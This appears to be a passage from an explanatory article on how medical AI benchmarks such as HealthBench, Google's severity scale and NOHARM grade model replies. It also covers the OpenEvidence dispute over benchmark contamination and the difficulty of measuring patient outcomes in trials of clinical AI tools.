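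Neither method makes a rare, dangerous error stand out. Suppose the right advice for chest pain earns 10 points and the dangerous advice loses 10, the largest penalty available. The system that sends 95 of 100 patients to the emergency department and tells five to stay at home then gets 95 scores of 1 and five of −1, for an average of 0.90. If negative scores become 0, the average is 0.95. A reader would notice the problem much sooner if the benchmark also reported that 5% of replies could have killed someone.

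Zheng and colleagues call HealthBench's scoring compensatory because points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. Their own Chinese test instead requires a reply to meet a minimum number of the 30 criteria for its case. This prevents a reply from passing on a few easy points, but a reply could still pass while missing the most important criterion.

### Where the criteria come from

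Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria from their own judgement. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that this could make regional habits and individual clinicians' quirks the standard, and that automated grading may add its own biases. They consider the problem worst in low- and middle-income countries, where local guidelines may not match the criteria and HealthBench has few questions on neglected tropical diseases.

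One proposal would link each criterion to a guideline with a recorded version history and give more weight to criteria with stronger evidence under GRADE. Graders could override a guideline where local circumstances justify it. The proposal also covers training, because developers can use a rubric's points as a reward. A model rewarded for naming amoxicillin would learn to avoid doxycycline even where doxycycline is a sound choice.

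*GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another. In the pneumonia rubric, the writer's judgement is the only basis for giving the drug 7 points and the safety advice 3. If each were worth 5, the same doxycycline reply with safety advice would score 0.5 instead of 0.3 under the narrow wording.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows that criteria can be linked to their sources. Its developers drew on about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents, and attached a source record to every criterion that makes a medical claim, including the issuing body, year, version, region and exact passage. When a guideline changes, they can find the criteria that depend on it and recheck them. When the 2025 pneumonia update appeared, such a system would have flagged any American criterion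 requiring at least five days of antibiotics.

Defenders of physician-written criteria argue that guidelines are also largely expert opinion, since fewer than one in ten American heart recommendations rest on more than one randomised trial or an equivalent analysis. But a guideline does at least have a date, a panel and published reasons that others can challenge. Defenders also point out that linking a criterion to a guideline doesn't make it accept more answers. The criterion "Names amoxicillin" could cite NICE correctly and still fail an American doctor who chooses doxycycline. The record therefore has to cover every guideline that applies to the patient.

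Many HealthBench criteria also concern matters that treatment guidelines seldom settle, such as whether a reply asks for missing facts or suits a worried parent. Experienced clinicians are a reasonable source of such criteria, and patients might be a better one.

Warner and colleagues report that several physicians validated HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which apply to 3,671 of its conversations. This partly guards against individual quirks, but several physicians can share a regional habit. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its judge, GPT-4.1, matched or beat the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third. GPT-4.1 may still share physicians' biases. Mutisya and colleagues are right about criteria that make claims about treatment, but their remedy matters less for the other criteria.

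*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It collects cases from online medical communities, turns the advice of verified doctors into criteria, and scores replies with nearly the same formula as HealthBench. Before scoring, a model compares each piece of advice with guidelines and research, and the researchers drop the whole case if the evidence contradicts any of it. This removes bad advice but doesn't add good alternatives. If the forum doctor recommended amoxicillin, a reply recommending doxycycline can still lose points. The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored only 39.2%, and it may have lost some points for giving sound advice that the forum doctor didn't give.

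### OpenEvidence and the *Nature Medicine* comparison

The fairness of HealthBench became a commercial dispute in 2026, after *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of general-purpose models with AI tools built for doctors. An earlier version, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench. The two clinical tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which belongs to the publisher Wolters Kluwer. The published study used newer general models, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives its scores:

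| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Above 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Gemini | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| Claude | Above 89.6% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

OpenEvidence attacked the study on LinkedIn. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company argued that the general models had already seen the test questions and answers. It also said that HealthBench scored replies largely on "arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices", citing a case where its tool scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header.

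Several parties had money or reputation at stake. OpenEvidence competes with the general models for doctors' attention, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI created HealthBench and makes GPT, which came first on it. In the earlier version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also did the grading. Eric Oermann, the senior author, disclosed consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini, and shares in three other companies. That version lists no other competing interests.

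The company's complaint about style has some support. In the earlier version, the general models as a group were significantly better on completeness, communication and awareness of context, but the researchers reported no such advantage on accuracy. But an incomplete answer is more than a style problem if the missing sentence tells a patient when to call an ambulance. The general models also did significantly better on emergency referrals, and the overall gap of 25 points across hundreds of conversations can't be explained by one email header.

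One reviewer wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the study's design and conclusions had "fundamental flaws". Kucharski quotes a concern about circularity, because the benchmarks, the scoring norms and the models' training share origins. The researchers then added a third test, based on real questions from physicians, and the general models won that too. This weakens the circularity objection but doesn't remove it, since the same team ran all three tests.

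*OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence's new model, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026. Google's team of physicians had judged about 2.9% of MedQA's answer keys to be wrong, or roughly 37 of the 1,273 questions. If they were right, Darwin could get a perfect score on the original keys only by answering all 37 incorrectly. It would be more likely to do that if it had learned the keys, as OpenEvidence alleged its rivals' models had.

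### Google's four-point scale

A severity scale starts from the reference but asks how much a departure from it matters. Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google, who built the test with American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, grade each reply as follows:

| Grade | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent or acceptable | Matches the recommendation, or is a clinically appropriate alternative |
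| 3 | Minor deviation | Suboptimal but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
| 2 | Moderate deviation | A clinically significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose, or a missed sign of a life-threatening illness |

The top grade makes the scale useful for questions with several good answers. Its example of an acceptable alternative is an equivalent drug from the same class, and the judge's longer instructions also accept equivalent first-line regimens and other valid tests. When the researchers turn an article into a reference, they record the alternatives it lists for each treatment.

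The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, works in two steps:

1. It summarises what the reference requires and what the reply recommends, and lists the substantive differences without grading them.
2. It checks for a major deviation, then a moderate one, then a minor one, and gives the top grade only if it finds none.

This order stops good points from cancelling out a dangerous one. A reply with excellent advice on rest and fluids still gets a 1 if it recommends an unsafe dose.

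#### How well the judge matched physicians

The judge gave the same grade as a physician to 178 of 200 AI-written plans (89%) and came within one grade on 192. But physicians gave 158 of the plans the top grade of 4, so a judge that gave every plan a 4 would have matched them 79% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.67.

The judge did worst on the plans that matter most, the 42 that physicians faulted. It gave 28 of them (67%) the same grade as the physicians did, and gave another 13 the top grade. It caught the only plan with a major deviation, but one case can't show how reliably it would catch others.

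Even these figures may overstate the judge's performance, because the researchers adjusted its instructions using the same 200 plans, and the physicians saw an earlier version's grade before confirming or correcting it. Bergamaschi and colleagues call for a blinded check on new plans that include more severe errors.

#### The five pneumonia answers

Applied to the five answers, the scale would probably give these grades:

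| Answer | Patient in the United States | Patient in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days | 3 or 4: right drug, half the listed dose | 4 |
| Amoxicillin 1 g three times daily | 4 | 4: NICE lets doctors go above 500 mg |
| Doxycycline | 4 | 3: safe, but less preferred without a reason to avoid amoxicillin |
| An oral antibiotic | 2: no treatment that the patient could start | 2 |
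| Ciprofloxacin | 2, or 1 from a strict judge | 2, or 1 from a strict judge |

Ciprofloxacin works poorly against the pneumococcus, the bacterium that most often causes this kind of pneumonia, so the patient might go largely untreated while risking serious side effects. In a mild case, this is a significant error but not an immediate danger, which fits grade 2. A judge who read the British regulator's warning as ruling the drug out would give a 1.

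The grades separate doxycycline from ciprofloxacin in both countries, which the one-word reference could not do. This distinction is lost if a benchmark publishes only the share of replies with the top grade. For the British patient, doxycycline, "an oral antibiotic" and ciprofloxacin would then all count as failures. Bergamaschi and colleagues publish the full distribution of grades for their main test. Major deviations made up less than 1% of replies in every configuration, so most of the models' failures were much less serious than an error rate alone would suggest.

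### NOHARM's list of possible actions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, grade each recommended action instead of the whole reply. They drew 100 cases in ten specialties from questions that family doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug at a given dose.

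Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 on a version of the RAND/UCLA scale combined with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm:

| Rating | If the reply recommends the action | If the reply leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Correct | Severe, moderate or mild harm |
| 4 to 6 | No penalty | No penalty |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Mild, moderate or severe harm | Correct |

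The physicians could also mark actions as equivalent. In the pneumonia case, they could link amoxicillin and doxycycline so a reply recommending one would not lose marks for leaving out the other. Wu and colleagues admit that such links simplify real care, where the choice of drug can change which tests and follow-up a patient needs.

The main score is an F1 that weights each action by severity. Suppose a severe action counts 4, a moderate one 2 and a mild one 1, and a case has one appropriate action of each kind. Two replies each recommend two of the three, plus one mildly harmful action. The first misses the moderate action, so its precision is 5/6, its recall is 5/7 and its F1 is 0.77. The second misses the severe action, and its F1 is 0.55. An unweighted F1 would be 0.67 for both.

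Depending on the AI system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. That adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system. The comparison is fair for a patient who would otherwise get no advice, but less so for one whose doctor would have acted anyway.

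These figures describe potential harm, on the assumption that someone follows the reply exactly and does nothing else. No patient received the advice.

NOHARM also reversed the *Nature Medicine* ranking. The four clinical tools in the test, which search medical sources before answering, outperformed the four best general models. The questions may explain part of the difference, since HealthBench covers conversations with patients as well as professionals, while NOHARM covers consultations between doctors. How researchers accessed the tools may also matter. Vishwanath and colleagues typed questions into the clinical tools by hand but ran the general models through their programming interfaces. Wu and colleagues tested some products both ways and always got lower scores when entering questions by hand, though they ran the two tests at different times.

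### What severity scales miss

Severity needs its own judges, who may disagree about it more than about whether an action is right. Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise lowered it by one level. If two physicians rate an omission 9 and the third rates it 8, it counts as moderate. This rule prevents one alarmed specialist from dominating the score, but it understates some real dangers. Most of the raters came from academic hospitals, where doctors may expect more tests and referrals than a rural clinic could offer.

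Omissions are hard to weigh because good doctors leave some things out on purpose. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine family doctors write plans for 200 cases, and 50.5% of the plans got the top grade. After the doctors saw an AI's recommendations and revised their plans, 70.0% did. The researchers don't conclude that half the original plans were poor, because more than half of the cases needed hospital or specialist care. Doctors also write short notes, spread tests over several visits and expect a pharmacist to catch some errors.

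NOHARM's software judge also often marked an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it. A doctor who writes "treat as mild pneumonia at home" may assume the patient will return if breathing gets worse, but a patient reading the same words might not know to. The penalty should therefore depend on who the reply is for.

These rules reward answers that recommend more actions. In NOHARM, a prompt that encouraged completeness raised the general models' scores. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that longer wording hardly affected their judge when the recommended actions stayed the same, but a model loses no points for adding every possible test. Their paper cites research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, at a substantially higher projected cost.

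Suppose a reply to the pneumonia question recommends the right amoxicillin course and adds ten unnecessary blood tests. If each test wrongly suggests a problem in 5% of healthy people, and the results are independent, the patient has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Google's scale penalises unnecessary hospital admission and premature surgery, but its instructions are much less specific about unnecessary tests. NOHARM's physicians were told to ignore cost, and many wasteful actions scored 4–6, which carries no penalty.

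A benchmark could count low-value actions and report them beside the harm score, or limit a reply to the five most important steps. The limit would test whether a model can prioritize, but it would work poorly for complicated patients who need eight things done.

### Measuring what happens to patients

Every method described so far compares a reply with somebody's opinion of good care. Kaul and Khurshid want systems tested on what happened to real patients. They compare the way systems are tested now with two mistakes that medicine tried to correct in the 1990s. Doctors had relied too heavily on individual experts, and trials had measured substitutes for health, such as the level of a substance in the blood, instead of whether patients lived longer. A rubric score is a similar substitute, since it measures the quality of a reply instead of the patient's health.

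Some of the best evidence on how hard outcomes are to measure comes from Kenya. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that checked clinicians' decisions at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company working with OpenAI. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and physicians reviewing the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant.

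A later trial of essentially the same system by Agweyu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned groups to have the assistant or go without. Bergamaschi and colleagues report that the assistant improved the quality of records and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days by a statistically significant amount. The better plans may have made no difference to patients, perhaps because many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, or the trial may have missed a small benefit.

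The assistant's effect also depends on how clinicians use it. Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 visits in Kenyan primary care, in which 99% of an AI tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines and the tool corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their records. When they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones. A benchmark would score this tool's advice highly and miss the harm from how clinicians used it.

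Those 8% of visits help explain why outcome trials are so expensive. Suppose treatment fails in 4% of all patients, and the AI improves care in 8% of visits, cutting failures among those patients from 10% to 5%. The overall failure rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points, to 3.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomized whole clinics rather than individual patients.

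A trial restricted to visits where the AI would change the plan would need only about 430 patients in each group, but researchers would have to screen nearly 11,000 visits to find them. It would also need equipoise, or real uncertainty about which plan is better, because researchers could not ethically withhold a correction to a plainly dangerous prescription.

Even a well-designed trial can be out of date when it ends, because newer models may have replaced the one it tested. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared five generations of Google's Flash model, the oldest from 2025. Outcomes also can't settle choices that depend on what patients value, such as the choice between lumpectomy and mastectomy. For now, doctors are using these tools with little evidence of whether they help or harm patients. The journalist Spichak, writing in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found a lack of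 independent evaluations and of real-world data on whether AI tools improve patients' health.
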